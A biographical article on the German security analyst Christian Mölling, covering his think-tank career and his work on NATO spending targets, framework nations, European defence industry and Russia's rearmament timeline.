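# Christian Mölling, German security and defence analyst

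## How did Christian Mölling become a defence analyst?

Christian Mölling (born 1973) is a German political scientist who works on armed forces, arms procurement and the defence industry in Europe. He directs the think tank EDINA ("European Defence in a New Age") and is Senior Adviser at the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels (European Policy Centre, *Christian Mölling*). He has spent most of his working life at think tanks, after a technical apprenticeship and a year in the ambulance service.

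### What a think tank does in German security policy

A think tank is an institute that does research to advise politicians, officials and the public. A member of parliament who has to vote on a new helicopter can ask the defence ministry about it, but the ministry is in favour of buying it. Think-tank researchers offer a second opinion. They write short papers, testify at committee hearings and talk to officials in private.

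Mölling's longest post before 2017 was at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin institute that advises the German parliament (the Bundestag) and government on foreign and security policy. SWP is legally a private foundation but is funded mainly with public money. For 2024, it reports a grant of €18.6 million from the Chancellery's budget and €5.4 million from other sources. SWP's *Legal Status* describes its purpose as conducting research "in consultation with the German Bundestag and the German government" to provide independent advice.

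University researchers mostly take their questions from their discipline and write for other academics. SWP's staff of about seventy also review one another's work before publication, but they choose questions that parliament and government face or ought to face. SWP differs more sharply from a ministry, whose officials defend a single position. According to SWP's *How We Work*, the institute takes no stand on political issues, and its researchers may contradict each other. Mölling's SWP papers therefore gave his own view.

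The state thus pays people to criticise its own policy, so others may suspect them of going easy on it. SWP's main safeguard is its Council, where the Bundestag parties, the ministries, and members from public life and academia all have seats and no group has a majority. It is harder for outsiders to tell how much effect the advice has, because SWP keeps most of its personal consultations confidential.

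### Training and posts up to 2017

According to a 2019 CV published by the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), which employed him from 2017, Mölling trained as a communications electronics technician at Deutsche Telekom from 1990 to 1993. He then did civilian service in place of conscription until 1994, working as a paramedic with Johanniter-Unfall-Hilfe, an ambulance and relief organisation. From 1994 to 2000 he studied for a diploma in social science at Duisburg. *Christian Mölling*, a profile by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, also lists a stay at the University of Warwick in England, which is not in the CV, and gives his subjects as political science, history and economics.

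Mölling's first research job, from 2000 to 2004, was at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg. There he coordinated a project on preventive arms control, the restriction of military technologies before armies deploy them, and later studied collateral damage in four cases of modern warfare. In 2004 and 2005 he consulted for the German Institute for Human Rights in Berlin on human rights in EU and UN operations.

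Mölling began a doctorate at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich in 2005 and spent much of it elsewhere. In 2006 he was a guest at the EU Institute for Security Studies in Paris from January to April, then at the Royal United Services Institute in London from May to August. From October to December he worked in the political-military section of Germany's mission to the EU in Brussels, the only time in a government office that he lists. He returned to Paris from June to October 2007, this time at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique.

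In his thesis, *Europas strategische Kohärenz* ("Europe's strategic coherence"), completed in 2009, Mölling examined how well three EU policies fitted together between 1999, when EU governments set about building a common defence policy, and 2007. The policies were military crisis management (sending troops to conflicts abroad), cooperation on armaments, and non-proliferation (the effort to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction). Such policies may not fit together if, for example, governments promise a force for missions abroad but then fail to agree on the aircraft to carry it.

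Mölling worked on strategy and doctrine at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies from November 2007 to October 2009, then at SWP from November 2009 to September 2015. In October 2015 he joined the Berlin office of the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF), a foundation and think tank, as Senior Resident Fellow. His subjects changed little. He wrote policy briefs there on an EU defence strategy and on deterrence (preventing an attack by convincing the opponent that it would fail or cost too much), many of them with Claudia Major, with whom he had already written at SWP. He left for DGAP in February 2017.

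### European Defence Monitoring

Mölling arrived at SWP during the financial crisis, when European governments were cutting their armed forces, each by its own plan. Nobody had a good picture of the cuts' combined effect. The European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states develop military capabilities together, invited bids for a contract to provide one. The call, published by Research Professional News, covered the continuous collection and statistical analysis of open-source data, a predictive analysis, and a study of new projects in which states pool or share equipment. SWP won the contract, worth €400,000 over four years, and Mölling led the project, European Defence Monitoring, from January 2012 to September 2015. SWP now states that it takes no research commissions, and this contract comes close to one because the client set the tasks. However, SWP accepts outside money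 for projects that suit its own research agenda, as this one plainly did.

Mölling, Chagnaud and colleagues (2014) explained in *European Defence Monitoring (EDM)* that they used only unclassified material so that others could check and repeat the work. Much of it came from *The Military Balance*, the International Institute for Strategic Studies' yearly inventory of the world's armed forces, and they added ministry documents, official statements and press reports. For the 28 states then in the EU, they recorded budgets, stated military ambitions, equipment, types of unit, planned purchases, joint projects and the state of the defence industry.

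Armies organise themselves differently, so the team converted every unit into "company equivalents". A company counts as 1, a battalion as 3, a brigade as 27 and a division as 81. A country with one infantry brigade and two separate infantry battalions scores 33. The team also devised a "criticality index", which rises when there are fewer units of some kind in Europe, when fewer countries own them, and when the owners' shares are more uneven. Airborne early-warning aircraft, which only four states had, are highly critical because all the others are affected if one owner scraps its fleet to save money.

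The number of main battle tanks fell from 15,631 in 1999 to 5,218 in 2012, though the team calls its 1999 figures very rough. The team also found that Europe had more than 2,000 fighter aircraft and that most EU states owned some. But most of those states depended on larger ones for the tankers that refuel fighters in flight and the electronic-warfare aircraft that protect them, so many could not have run an air campaign without help.

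Data like these can show how holdings change and where many countries rely on a few, but not whether the equipment works. Mölling and his colleagues note in their annex that the figures do not cover readiness, so a hundred tanks count as a hundred even if seventy are waiting for spare parts. They also had to assume adequate training and doctrine everywhere, which they admit does not match reality.

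### "NATO's Two Percent Illusion"

Mölling also asked what forces can do, as opposed to what they cost, in a four-page SWP paper of August 2014, the best example of his early work. Russia had annexed Crimea that spring, and the United States was pressing its NATO allies to spend 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. Of NATO's members, only the United States, Britain, Estonia and Greece did so. The alliance's leaders were due to meet in Wales in September.

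In *NATO's Two Percent Illusion* (2014), Mölling argued that the alliance's defence spending target measured the wrong thing and that many European members would never meet it. He gave the example of Greece, which met the target only because its economy had shrunk faster than its defence budget.

A hypothetical country has an economy of €200 billion and spends €3.8 billion, or 1.9 per cent of it, on defence. In a slump, the economy shrinks to €150 billion and the government cuts defence spending to €3.04 billion. The share rises to 2.03 per cent, so the country now meets the target while spending €760 million less on its forces. A neighbour starts from the same figures, but its economy grows to €230 billion and it raises defence spending to €4.2 billion. It misses the target because its share falls to 1.83 per cent.

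Spending a given share of GDP on defence also doesn't determine what the money buys. Mölling wrote that since the Cold War many European governments had come to treat defence budgets as social policy, a way to keep people employed in barracks and arms factories. NATO's definition of defence spending includes the pensions of retired soldiers, so two countries can both report 2 per cent while one of them buys far less equipment. Mölling put the yearly rise in the cost of weapons systems at 5 to 10 per cent. If a country's economy grows by 3 per cent a year and it spends a constant share of GDP on equipment, then after ten years it can buy about 83 per cent as much as before if costs rise by 5 per cent a year, and about 52 per cent if they rise by 10 per cent.

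His argument about critical mass is less obvious. When armies were large, capability rose roughly in proportion to spending, but small forces have thresholds. A navy with three ships of a kind can usually keep one at sea while the second is in refit and the third trains its crew. With only one ship, it has none at sea for long stretches. A small change in spending matters enormously near such a threshold and hardly at all elsewhere, and a percentage doesn't show where the threshold lies.

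Mölling accepted that closing NATO's gaps would cost more, but he criticised Berlin for rejecting the target in the name of efficiency without offering an alternative. He proposed ranking capabilities by scarcity. Allies would gain points for supplying what the alliance lacked and lose points for large surpluses. This looks very much like the criticality index with a scoring system added. Germany would contribute field hospitals, reconnaissance and transport. It would also act as a framework nation, a larger state that supplies the core of a military formation to which smaller allies add their units. It would lead four brigades and provide at most 60 per cent of their capabilities, so that it had to find partners for the rest.

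Defenders of the target could accept nearly all of this. Techau (2015), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, considered 2 per cent a poor measure of capability but thought it mattered politically, because it raised the question of who would look after Europe's security now that American forces in Europe had shrunk and European ones had withered. The percentage is also easy to check from a defence budget and national accounts, whereas Mölling's ranking would require allies to agree on which gaps count most and to disclose things about their forces that they prefer to keep secret. A crude target may therefore raise spending more than a better one, because governments have less room to dispute it. Mölling seems to have seen some merit in this argument. In January 2016, at GMF, he published a comment on Germany's larger defence budget with the subtitle "Analytically Wrong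 but Politically Right".

### What became of the target

According to NATO, its defence ministers first agreed on the 2 per cent guideline in 2006, though Mölling dated it to 2002. In Wales the heads of government adopted it along with a second guideline, relevant to part of his complaint, that at least a fifth of defence spending should go on major equipment. Most members stayed below 2 per cent for years, but combined spending by the European allies and Canada rose from 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to NATO (2026).

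In March 2026 Al-Monitor (2026) reported that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had announced that every ally had declared spending of at least 2 per cent for 2025. DW, the German broadcaster, pointed out that ten of them had declared between 2.00 and 2.05 per cent. Figures for actual spending came out in July. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an overview by an Estonian think tank, shows that three of those ten fell short: Czechia at 1.86 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48. The forecast in Mölling's title was therefore wrong for most of the alliance, but the number of declarations just above 2 per cent suggests that some governments set their budgets to reach that figure.

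At The Hague in 2025, NATO members promised to meet a new target of 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for related spending such as protecting infrastructure and networks. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) shows five allies reaching the 3.5 per cent figure in 2026 and seventeen reaching the 1.5 per cent figure. Germany reported €124.7 billion for 2026, or 2.69 per cent of GDP, according to *124.7 billion euros* (2026), an article on a public information portal about Germany. In 2014 Mölling had estimated that reaching 2 per cent would mean raising the defence budget from €32 billion to €52 billion, which he called a "gigantic armaments program". The 2026 sum is more than twice that €52 billion, though a decade of inflation and NATO's broader definition of defence spending mean the two are not strictly comparable.

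The new target is still a share of GDP, but the allies linked the 3.5 per cent to NATO's Capability Targets, the forces and equipment that the alliance asks each member to provide. They must also submit yearly plans for reaching the spending target. This is much closer to what Mölling wanted in 2014. His doubt about what the money buys still applies. ICDS records both rising budgets and the cancellation of two large projects: the Future Combat Air System (a joint European fighter programme) and Germany's F126 frigate.

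## What has he done since joining DGAP in 2017, and where does he work now?

Mölling worked at DGAP from February 2017 until 31 August 2024, longer than he has worked for any other employer. He then directed a programme at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, until April 2025. He now runs EDINA, a Berlin think tank with the same name as a series of studies he worked on at DGAP, and advises the European Policy Centre (EPC) in Brussels.

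### Deputy director of a research institute

DGAP, founded in 1955 partly on the model of the Council on Foreign Relations and Chatham House, is an association with more than 2,500 members and its own research institute. Mölling was deputy director of the institute, a smaller job than deputy director of the association. He also headed the institute's programme on security, defence and armaments, later its Center for Security and Defense.

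The main change from SWP, with its federal grant, was that outside clients paid for much of Mölling's work at DGAP. His 2019 CV lists projects for the foreign ministries of Britain, Germany, Sweden and Finland, for Germany's interior ministry and for NATO. Norway's defence ministry paid for another, on security in northern Europe, with partner institutes in Washington, London and Oslo. Some of this work had little to do with armies. The Swedish project dealt with the police officers, judges and other civilians whom the EU sends to crises, and the interior ministry's project dealt with preventing violent extremism. DGAP's own projects included one on the future of the German arms industry and one on arms exports.

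A ministry that commissions a study chooses the question, even if it leaves the answer to the researchers. Contact with companies raises a harder problem. His CV lists American and European defence companies, investment managers, trade unions and law firms alongside ministries and parliaments under the heading of advice and hearings. It gives no dates or fees, so it doesn't show whether any company paid him. Researchers who study the arms industry have to talk to companies, which know where production is held up but publish little about it. These contacts also feed an old suspicion that think tanks lobby for the industry. DGAP (2025) complained in its magazine that people often revile think tanks as an "arms lobby" or mock them as an ivory tower.

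### What the EU could do without Britain

In 2018 Mölling led two projects on Brexit for the British Foreign Office, both with the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London. One of them led to *Protecting Europe*, which he and seven co-authors published on 28 November 2018, four months before Britain was due to leave the EU. *Protecting Europe* examines whether the EU could still meet its "level of ambition", the range of military operations that its governments say they want to be able to carry out, without British forces.

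The two institutes were well placed to ask this question because IISS had the data, in *The Military Balance*, and Mölling's co-authors Marie-Louise Chagnaud and Torben Schütz had both worked with him at SWP. The SWP team's criticality index also helps explain why Brexit could matter more than Britain's share of the equipment suggests, since the EU loses scarce aircraft whether a member state scraps them or leaves the union.

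Suppose that EU states own ten aircraft of some rare type, four of them British, and that a third of any fleet is ready to fly at a given moment. With Britain they can send three, and without it two. An operation that needs three is now beyond them, although they have lost only four aircraft in ten. (The numbers are invented, but this is the same threshold problem that Mölling had described in his 2014 paper on the 2 per cent target.)

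The client had a stake in the result, because Britain was negotiating its future relations with the EU and evidence that the others would miss its forces would help it. Outsiders can check a count of ships and aircraft against public inventories, but it is harder for them to check the choice of operations to test, which gives a researcher more room to make a gap look large or small.

In 2017 Mölling and Claudia Major called Brexit "a political problem, not a military one" in the title of a paper on security and defence. This is compatible with a study of military gaps, though the two seem slightly at odds. British forces stayed in NATO and could still defend Europe, but the EU could no longer assume that they might join its own operations.

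### Statements to the Bundestag

Mölling submitted written statements as an outside expert to three Bundestag committee hearings. The economic affairs committee heard him on arms exports on 24 September 2018. The subcommittee on disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation held the other two hearings, on German technical support for arms production abroad on 30 January 2019 and on arms control in general on 15 May 2019.

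Production abroad is a difficult case for export policy. A company needs a government licence to ship shells out of Germany, but if its engineers help a factory in another country make them, that country's rules govern the exports. Members who want strict controls see this as a loophole. However, Mölling wrote in a later study that European manufacturers had come to rely on customers outside the EU and NATO to maintain their skills and production lines, because their own governments had ordered too little for years. A government that blocks those exports has to order more itself or accept that some of the factories will close.

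Arms control had been his first research subject, in Hamburg. It was urgent again because the United States was about to leave the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement with Moscow that banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 31 January 2019, the day after the second hearing, DGAP published a paper by Mölling and Heinrich Brauß, a retired German general, on what Germany and NATO could do without the treaty.

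### EDINA as a series of studies

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, DGAP began a project called "European Defense in a New Age" (EDINA) with the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, the FDP, then part of the governing coalition. In *European Defense in A New Age (#EDINA)*, Hellmonds, Mölling and Winter (2023) collected reports on fifteen countries, from Norway to Turkey, to find out how governments' view of the threat had changed and what this meant for military cooperation. Theresa Winter was the foundation's adviser on defence policy.

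Four months later came a sequel on the defence industrial base, the companies, skills and technology from which Europe can equip its forces. Mölling and Hellmonds (2023), in *Security, Industry, and the Lost European Vision (#EDINA II)*, explained how they had gathered their material. DGAP invited experts from twelve countries to two workshops, in May and July 2023. Beforehand each expert wrote a country report from a common questionnaire, which asked for:

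- the five to seven largest companies, with their revenue, staff and current projects
- the effects of cooperation, imports, exports and competition on the industry's ability to deliver
- the industry's likely course over the next decade, and what might change it

The experts could revise their reports after the discussion, and the published study has chapters on fifteen countries.

This method is very different from the unit counts of European Defence Monitoring. A Bulgarian expert knows which repair works has orders and which survives on subsidies, and an inventory of tanks would not show that. But a Bulgarian and a French expert may mean different things when they call a company strong, and readers can't easily check whether they do.

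Mölling and Hellmonds sorted the countries by what their industries can make. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain form a core that can build almost every kind of weapon. Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and Greece take part in large joint programmes but cannot lead them. The industries of Poland and Turkey are growing fast, and by some measures Hungary's is too. Romania, Lithuania, Estonia and Bulgaria mostly make components and do maintenance.

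The authors inferred from this that European governments were split over what to buy. A western government that orders a European fighter keeps its own factories busy, so it will accept delays. A government nearer to Russia has reason to buy American, because it wants equipment soon, its companies rarely get a share of the big European programmes, and the purchase helps to keep the United States interested in its defence. South Korea had profited too, with Polish orders for tanks and artillery ammunition. Because of this split, the extra money released by the war would not by itself bring Europe's arms industries together, and the authors saw little appetite among EU members for giving the EU a larger role.

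They attributed this to economic interests, which had changed far less than the threat had. They wrote that no government would act against its own arms producers. That is too strong, since Germany had just ordered American F-35 fighters, as they point out. The claim is more plausible for governments that are not in a hurry. They also expected defence budgets to keep rising, which has proved right so far, as Germany's 2026 figure shows.

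The third study, *Preventing the Next War*, came out in November 2023 and was about how long NATO had to prepare for a possible Russian attack. Mölling continued to write about the arms industry in his last months at DGAP. In *Eine Industriepolitik für die Rüstung* ("An industrial policy for armaments"), Mölling and Schütz (2024) saw an enormous gap between Germany's military goals and what its factories could supply. They wanted the government to state its goals for the industry, rank them against its other aims, steer industrial, export and cooperation policy centrally, and provide enough money.

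### The Bertelsmann Stiftung

In September 2024 Mölling became director of the "Europe's Future" programme at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation that the publisher Reinhard Mohn set up in 1977. According to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the foundation designs and carries out all its projects itself, whereas many foundations give grants to others. Europe was one of its six programme areas in 2025, alongside subjects such as health and education.

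The job was broader than his previous one and involved more management. He shared responsibility for the programme's strategy with his co-director, Malte Zabel, and Daniela Schwarzer of the executive board, according to *Leadership Team for Program “Europe’s Future” complete*, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's interview with the new team. Lucas Guttenberg joined as senior adviser on economic policy the same week. Zabel said the programme had recently looked at security mainly through economics, and Mölling was to give security more weight. Mölling talked as much about delivery as about content. He wanted to get his colleagues' results to decision-makers in the right form and at the right time, and thought a think tank's relevance now depended partly on its speed.

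He and Schwarzer knew each other well. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, she worked at SWP, led GMF's Berlin office and directed DGAP from 2016 to 2021 before joining the foundation's board in May 2023. Mölling had worked at all three, and in February 2019 they wrote a commentary together on that year's Munich Security Conference. She may have brought him in, but the announcement doesn't confirm it, and people in the field keep meeting because Berlin has few institutes where a defence specialist can work.

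Mölling left in April 2025, after less than eight months. The foundation's page on him gives the dates but no reason, and later profiles by other organisations don't give a reason either. Schütz, who had joined the foundation in 2024, stayed until 2026, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Torben Schütz*. Schwarzer also seems to have left, judging by the three-member executive board that the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) announced for July.

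The EDINA series continued during these months with a different publisher. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation published the fourth study, *Crunch Time*, itself and had a summary on its website by January 2025. *Crunch Time* describes a survey of more than twenty countries that covered threat assessments, procurement and industry. It treats 2025 to 2030 as the decisive years because Europe had to become able to defend itself by 2030 while France and Germany were politically unstable and American policy might shift.

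The study proposes a ten-year moratorium during which the EU would treat all NATO countries alike in its defence programmes. These programmes currently favour companies inside the EU, which leaves out large producers in Britain and Turkey. The change would give armies more suppliers at a time when ammunition and air defence are in short supply. EU governments could object that their taxpayers would be helping to build up factories in countries outside the EU's laws and budget. The study also recommends that allies share burdens according to measurable results, as Mölling did in 2014.

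### EDINA as a think tank, and the EPC

Mölling gave the series' name to an organisation. In 2025 Table.Media, a German specialist news service, reported that he was setting up his own think tank in Berlin for armaments, defence and "overall defence", which includes the civilian side of preparing for war. By March 2026 Bruegel's profile listed him as director of the "EDINA-Initiative" and as an adviser to German ministries and parliament, international organisations and private companies. The EPC describes EDINA as a think tank. A London Speaker Bureau sales brochure, *Dr. Christian Mölling*, also lists research strategy, reorganisation and fundraising among the subjects he advises on.

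None of these profiles gives EDINA's legal form, staff or sources of money, and none lists a study that the new organisation has published. It could be an institute with several researchers, or it could be largely Mölling himself. SWP reports its federal grant each year, and the early EDINA studies named the foundation behind them, so readers could allow for the interests involved. Readers would want the same information about a young organisation whose director also advises companies.

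Mölling had his current position at the EPC by 2025 and still held it in August 2026. The EPC's page on him gives his title but not his duties, though it does show some of his writing. In February 2026 he argued against a German atomic bomb in the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. He and Schütz were also among the seventeen contributors to a collection that the EPC published on 15 June 2026.

Several older online profiles of Mölling are inaccurate. In June 2026, the English Wikipedia article on him listed his DGAP post as current and wrongly described him as deputy director of the whole association. The European Leadership Network, a London-based security policy group, still listed him at SWP, which he left in 2015.

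## With whom does he write, and what do they argue?

Mölling's most frequent co-author is Claudia Major, a political scientist who worked alongside him at SWP. They have mostly written about how European armies can work together and deter an attack. His next most frequent co-author is Torben Schütz, who began as an assistant on European Defence Monitoring. They have written about what European armies buy, who makes it and how long that takes.

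### Claudia Major and the framework nations

The 2019 CV from DGAP lists more than sixty items that Mölling wrote with Major from 2011 on, though some are the same text in two languages. Schütz appears on about ten. Major has worked at many of the same institutes as Mölling. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Dr. Claudia Major*, she worked at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies, DGAP and the EU Institute for Security Studies, and directed SWP's International Security Division. She also spent time in the NATO department of the German Foreign Office. She joined GMF in March 2025, eight years after Mölling left, and is now the senior vice president overseeing its work on transatlantic security and defence.

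Their paper of December 2014 was about framework nations, which Mölling had already recommended that August in his paper on the 2 per cent target. The concept was a German government proposal that started by accident, according to Major and Mölling (2017) in *The Twenty-First-Century German Question in European Defense*. At a NATO meeting in 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, surprised his own ministry by promising a new German initiative on cooperation. NATO's leaders backed the resulting concept at their Wales summit in September 2014. Shortly before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *NATO’s Framework Nations* pointed out that the allies had hardly discussed how to organise it.

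*The Framework Nations Concept* (Major and Mölling, 2014) starts from the premises that the United States had announced it would supply only half of each of NATO's capabilities, that no European state could carry out a military operation alone any more, and that most European forces would go on shrinking because of the financial crisis. Small states were already specialising in the few things they could still afford, but without coordinating what each would drop. Large states had kept a little of everything, which left them with what Major and Mölling called "bonsai armies".

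Under the concept, a group of states agrees for the long term who will provide which troops and equipment. The framework nation mainly provides logistics and command, and the smaller members add their specialities.

In a German-led brigade of 27 companies, the standard size in the SWP team's counts, Germany might provide the headquarters, the communications, the supply and repair units and most of the tanks and infantry. One neighbour might bring air defence, another the engineers who bridge rivers and clear mines, and a third the field hospital. None of the three could field a brigade alone, and without the partner's air defence Germany's own would be exposed to air attack. The December paper repeats Mölling's August proposal of four German-led brigades and adds a deadline of three years. It also caps Germany's share at 60 per cent. If that share is measured in companies, Germany could provide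 at most 16 of the 27, and partners would have to provide at least 11.

The idea appealed to Berlin partly for domestic reasons. The last reform of the Bundeswehr had kept its range of capabilities but cut the numbers needed to sustain an operation, and partners could supply those numbers. Partners would also help protect the remaining forces, because a finance minister can cut a purely national battalion without consulting anyone, but cutting one on which three allies depend does political damage abroad. Major and Mölling wanted an agreement quickly because every year without one, potential partners gave up tanks or air defence that a group could have kept.

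The concept's greatest weakness is that it makes the countries dependent on each other. If the neighbour providing air defence doesn't join a mission, the whole brigade may have to stay out too. If each of Germany's three partners had a 90% chance of joining a given mission and decided independently, all three would join only about 73% of the time, not counting Germany's own decision.

The other partners doubted Germany most. It had stayed out of the Libya intervention in 2011 and restricted its part in the EU's Congo mission in 2006, and its parliament has a say over deployments. Some allies also suspected Germany of using the concept to help its arms industry, since a small state that relies on German logistics has good reason to buy equipment that German workshops can repair.

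Major and Mölling reported these doubts themselves. They wanted the government to explain its decisions for and against operations, and to settle whether German constitutional law allowed such close, perhaps irreversible, dependence. Explanations would help, but they can't bind the next Bundestag, and an ally that has given up its own logistics needs a firmer commitment. The concept works much better for defending NATO territory, where every member has already promised to help, than for an intervention in Africa, where each government makes a new decision.

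After Crimea it developed in that direction. At first the government reduced it to a few bilateral projects, which Major and Mölling thought too small to change anything. Their later article reported that by 2017 sixteen countries had joined, among them two-thirds of NATO's European members, and the aim had grown from niche capabilities to divisions of about 15,000 soldiers. France had not offered to lead a group of its own, which made Germany the leader by default. Critics objected that Berlin was building large formations it would never have to use. That objection has become less convincing since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because such formations are meant to make an attack look hopeless. The Netherlands went furthest, and by 2023 all three of its combat brigades belonged to German divisions. The first, the Air Mobile Brigade, had already joined when Major and Mölling wrote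 their 2014 paper.

### Torben Schütz and the race against time

Schütz studied political science in Hanover and joined SWP as a project assistant in 2013. According to his page at Helmut Schmidt University, the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg, he left in 2016 to work as an independent adviser while also an associate fellow at DGAP, and was DGAP's research fellow for armament policy from February 2020 to January 2021. He then began a doctorate at the university, where he also worked for the Defence AI Observatory, a research group on military uses of artificial intelligence. In June 2025, while at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, he and Helena Quis published a text on how NATO's 1.5 per cent target for defence-related spending could make Europe more resilient.

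Mölling is now research director at EDINA, according to the author list in *Countdown to the NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026), a collection that Iana Maisuradze and Paul Taylor edited for the EPC.

Much of the two men's joint work at DGAP was about particular purchases, such as heavy transport helicopters or a successor to the Tornado combat aircraft. Their best-known joint text has a broader subject. DGAP's page for it lists both men as authors, although a library record credits only Mölling.

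Mölling and Schütz (2023), in *Preventing the Next War*, argued that once the intensive fighting in Ukraine ended, Russia would need six to ten years to rebuild its forces to the point where it might dare to attack NATO. NATO had to be ready at least a year before that, which gave it five to nine years. They allowed for that year because Moscow has to notice NATO's forces to be deterred by them, and a division that arrives in the last few months may defend Estonia well but comes too late to change the Kremlin's plans.

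The figures rest on several assumptions. Russia's leaders want to restore an empire and will go on wanting to, so NATO can reliably influence only its own strength. Russia's losses were concentrated in the army. The air force had lost about 10 to 15 per cent of its equipment, and the nuclear missile force and most of the navy were largely intact. Factories that now replace losses at the front will restock the army when the fighting stops, and sanctions will not prevent this. Russia can train about 280,000 recruits a year, or nearly 1.7 million in six years and 2.8 million in ten.

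The recruitment figure is of limited use, because trained men also need officers and vehicles to form brigades, and the army had lost a great many of both. Mölling and Schütz took the range of six to ten years from "experts and intelligence services", not from the recruitment figure. Their own contribution was to infer what the range meant for NATO.

They wrote that setting up a new production line for tanks or missiles takes at least two years. If NATO orders today, the new lines have three years to produce if it has to be ready in five years, and seven if it has to be ready in nine. Waiting a year to order would cut the new output by a third in the first case and a seventh in the second. A slow build-up is easier on budgets and spreads the cost over several governments, but if Russia turns out to need only six years, NATO can hardly catch up.

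They recommended that Germany order everything at once, including reserves, ammunition and spare parts, and choose proven systems that factories could produce in large numbers. They said it should even buy more armoured vehicles than it needed and let allies lease or buy the rest. They also proposed a compulsory internship in civil or military preparedness for everyone in Germany aged 18 to 65. That would involve tens of millions of people, and they didn't say how long the internship would last or what it would cost.

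Re: Russia's *Waiting for War* (2023) reviewed the paper by Mölling and Schütz and compared it with work by RAND, an American research organisation, on how Russia and NATO might go to war without either planning to seize territory. An incident leads to a response, the response leads to another incident, and neither side can back down. Nobody can predict when that might happen from a timetable for rebuilding an army. Strong forces may still help by making both sides more careful, but reliable communication matters most in such a crisis, and Mölling and Schütz left it out. Their logic also implies that if Moscow sees that its chance will be gone in year five, it has a reason to act in year four with whatever forces it has.

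Later official estimates vary mainly with the size of the war. In February 2025 Denmark's military intelligence service estimated that Russia could fight a regional war around the Baltic Sea about two years after the war in Ukraine ended or froze, and a large-scale war in Europe without American involvement after about five. It assumed that NATO would not rearm at the same pace. The five-year figure is just below the DGAP range. The two-year figure is far below it and arguably more relevant, since Mölling and Schütz used an attack on the Baltic states as their example.

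Washington is less worried about Russia. In her essay for the collection, Maisuradze quotes the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy, which describes Russia as a "persistent but manageable threat". Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, an American think tank, writes in the same collection that the United States no longer regards Russia as a conventional military challenge and that no future president is likely to fully adopt Europe's view of it. This would make the timetable harder to meet even if Russia needs the full ten years, because Europe would have to replace American forces as well as expand its own. The war was still going on in June 2026, so by the authors' rule the countdown had not begun.

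Events have supported some of their advice. In 2023 they warned that the planned Future Combat Air System would come too late, with production at least twelve years away, and the project has since collapsed. They also hoped that a more self-reliant Europe would help President Biden win re-election, and that Europe's relationship with Washington would become more balanced. The balance has shifted, but not in the way they meant. In 2026 the Trump administration decided to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, cancelled the deployment of cruise missiles there and cut the brigade combat teams assigned to Europe from four to three.

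In their essay for the EPC collection, "Europe needs a plan B for NATO", Mölling and Schütz expect the United States to provide only about half of NATO's combat power, or less, from 2027. The first premise of Mölling's 2014 paper with Major gave almost the same share, but Mölling and Schütz now worry that even this half might arrive late or not at all. They want governments to work through scenarios with little or no American help and to decide who in Europe would lead in a crisis. The framework nations never settled that question, and a brigade with a German headquarters can still have to wait for several capitals to agree on whether to fire.

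They also say that Europe can defend itself without the United States, though less comfortably and at first with more risk. Their one-page essay gives no figures for this, and another contributor, Chris Kremidas-Courtney of the EPC, gives a reason to doubt it. He puts the range of Europe's conventional weapons at 500 kilometres, too short to reach most of the bases and depots from which Russia would supply an attack.

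### Drones, military technology and AI

Mölling's earliest texts on drones are two short articles from the summer of 2013, one in German and one in French. In them, he and Jean-Pierre Maulny of IRIS, a Paris institute for international affairs, called for a European reconnaissance drone programme.

Such a programme would spread the cost of development over more aircraft. If a drone costs €1 billion to develop and one country buys twenty, each aircraft carries €50 million of that cost. If three countries buy sixty between them, the figure falls to about €17 million. But each government will want its own requirements and a share of the work for its own factories, and all three could buy American or Israeli drones much sooner. Germany, France, Italy and Spain ordered a joint model, the Eurodrone, in February 2022, nearly nine years after the articles. Russia invaded Ukraine the same month, and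 small, cheap drones soon became far more important on the battlefield than planners had expected.

In December 2016 Mölling and John Louth, a British defence-industry specialist, published a paper on what the American "third offset" strategy meant for Europe. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons for this, and from the 1970s on precision weapons and stealth aircraft. By 2014 Russia and China were catching up, so the Pentagon looked for a third advantage in robotics, autonomous systems and machines that help commanders decide faster.

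This creates a compatibility problem for allies. An American unit that exchanges target data in seconds gains little from a partner that sends it by voice radio, and may prefer to fight alone. But an ally that buys American systems to keep up becomes more dependent on American suppliers. European companies have an interest in how governments resolve this. According to the CV, Mölling also advised a GMF conference project on defence innovation and transatlantic strategy in 2016, and Airbus, which makes military aircraft and drones, paid for the project.

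In June 2019 he returned to the subject in a DGAP paper on new threats from the air, written with Schütz and Zoe Stanley-Lockman, an analyst of defence innovation. According to its subtitle, Germany, the EU and NATO needed political initiatives as well as new defence systems. That autumn, in *German Leadership in Arms Control*, Mölling and Schütz (2019) argued that one such political tool, arms control, exists to make war less likely by creating trust and limiting the most destabilising military options. Cutting the number of weapons is secondary. By this standard, an agreement that gives each side warning of the other's exercises may be a success even if it leaves every missile in place.

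Both are unlikely at present. Jamie Shea, a former NATO official who also wrote for the EPC collection, notes that the main treaties on missiles and conventional forces in Europe have disappeared and expects little progress soon. Meanwhile, the police now routinely deal with threats from the air. A 2026 Bundestag paper describes regular drone flights over military sites and important infrastructure in Germany, probably for spying. In February the European Commission's *Aktionsplan zur Drohnen- und Drohnenabwehrsicherheit* (2026) set out an EU plan for drone security and defence against drones.

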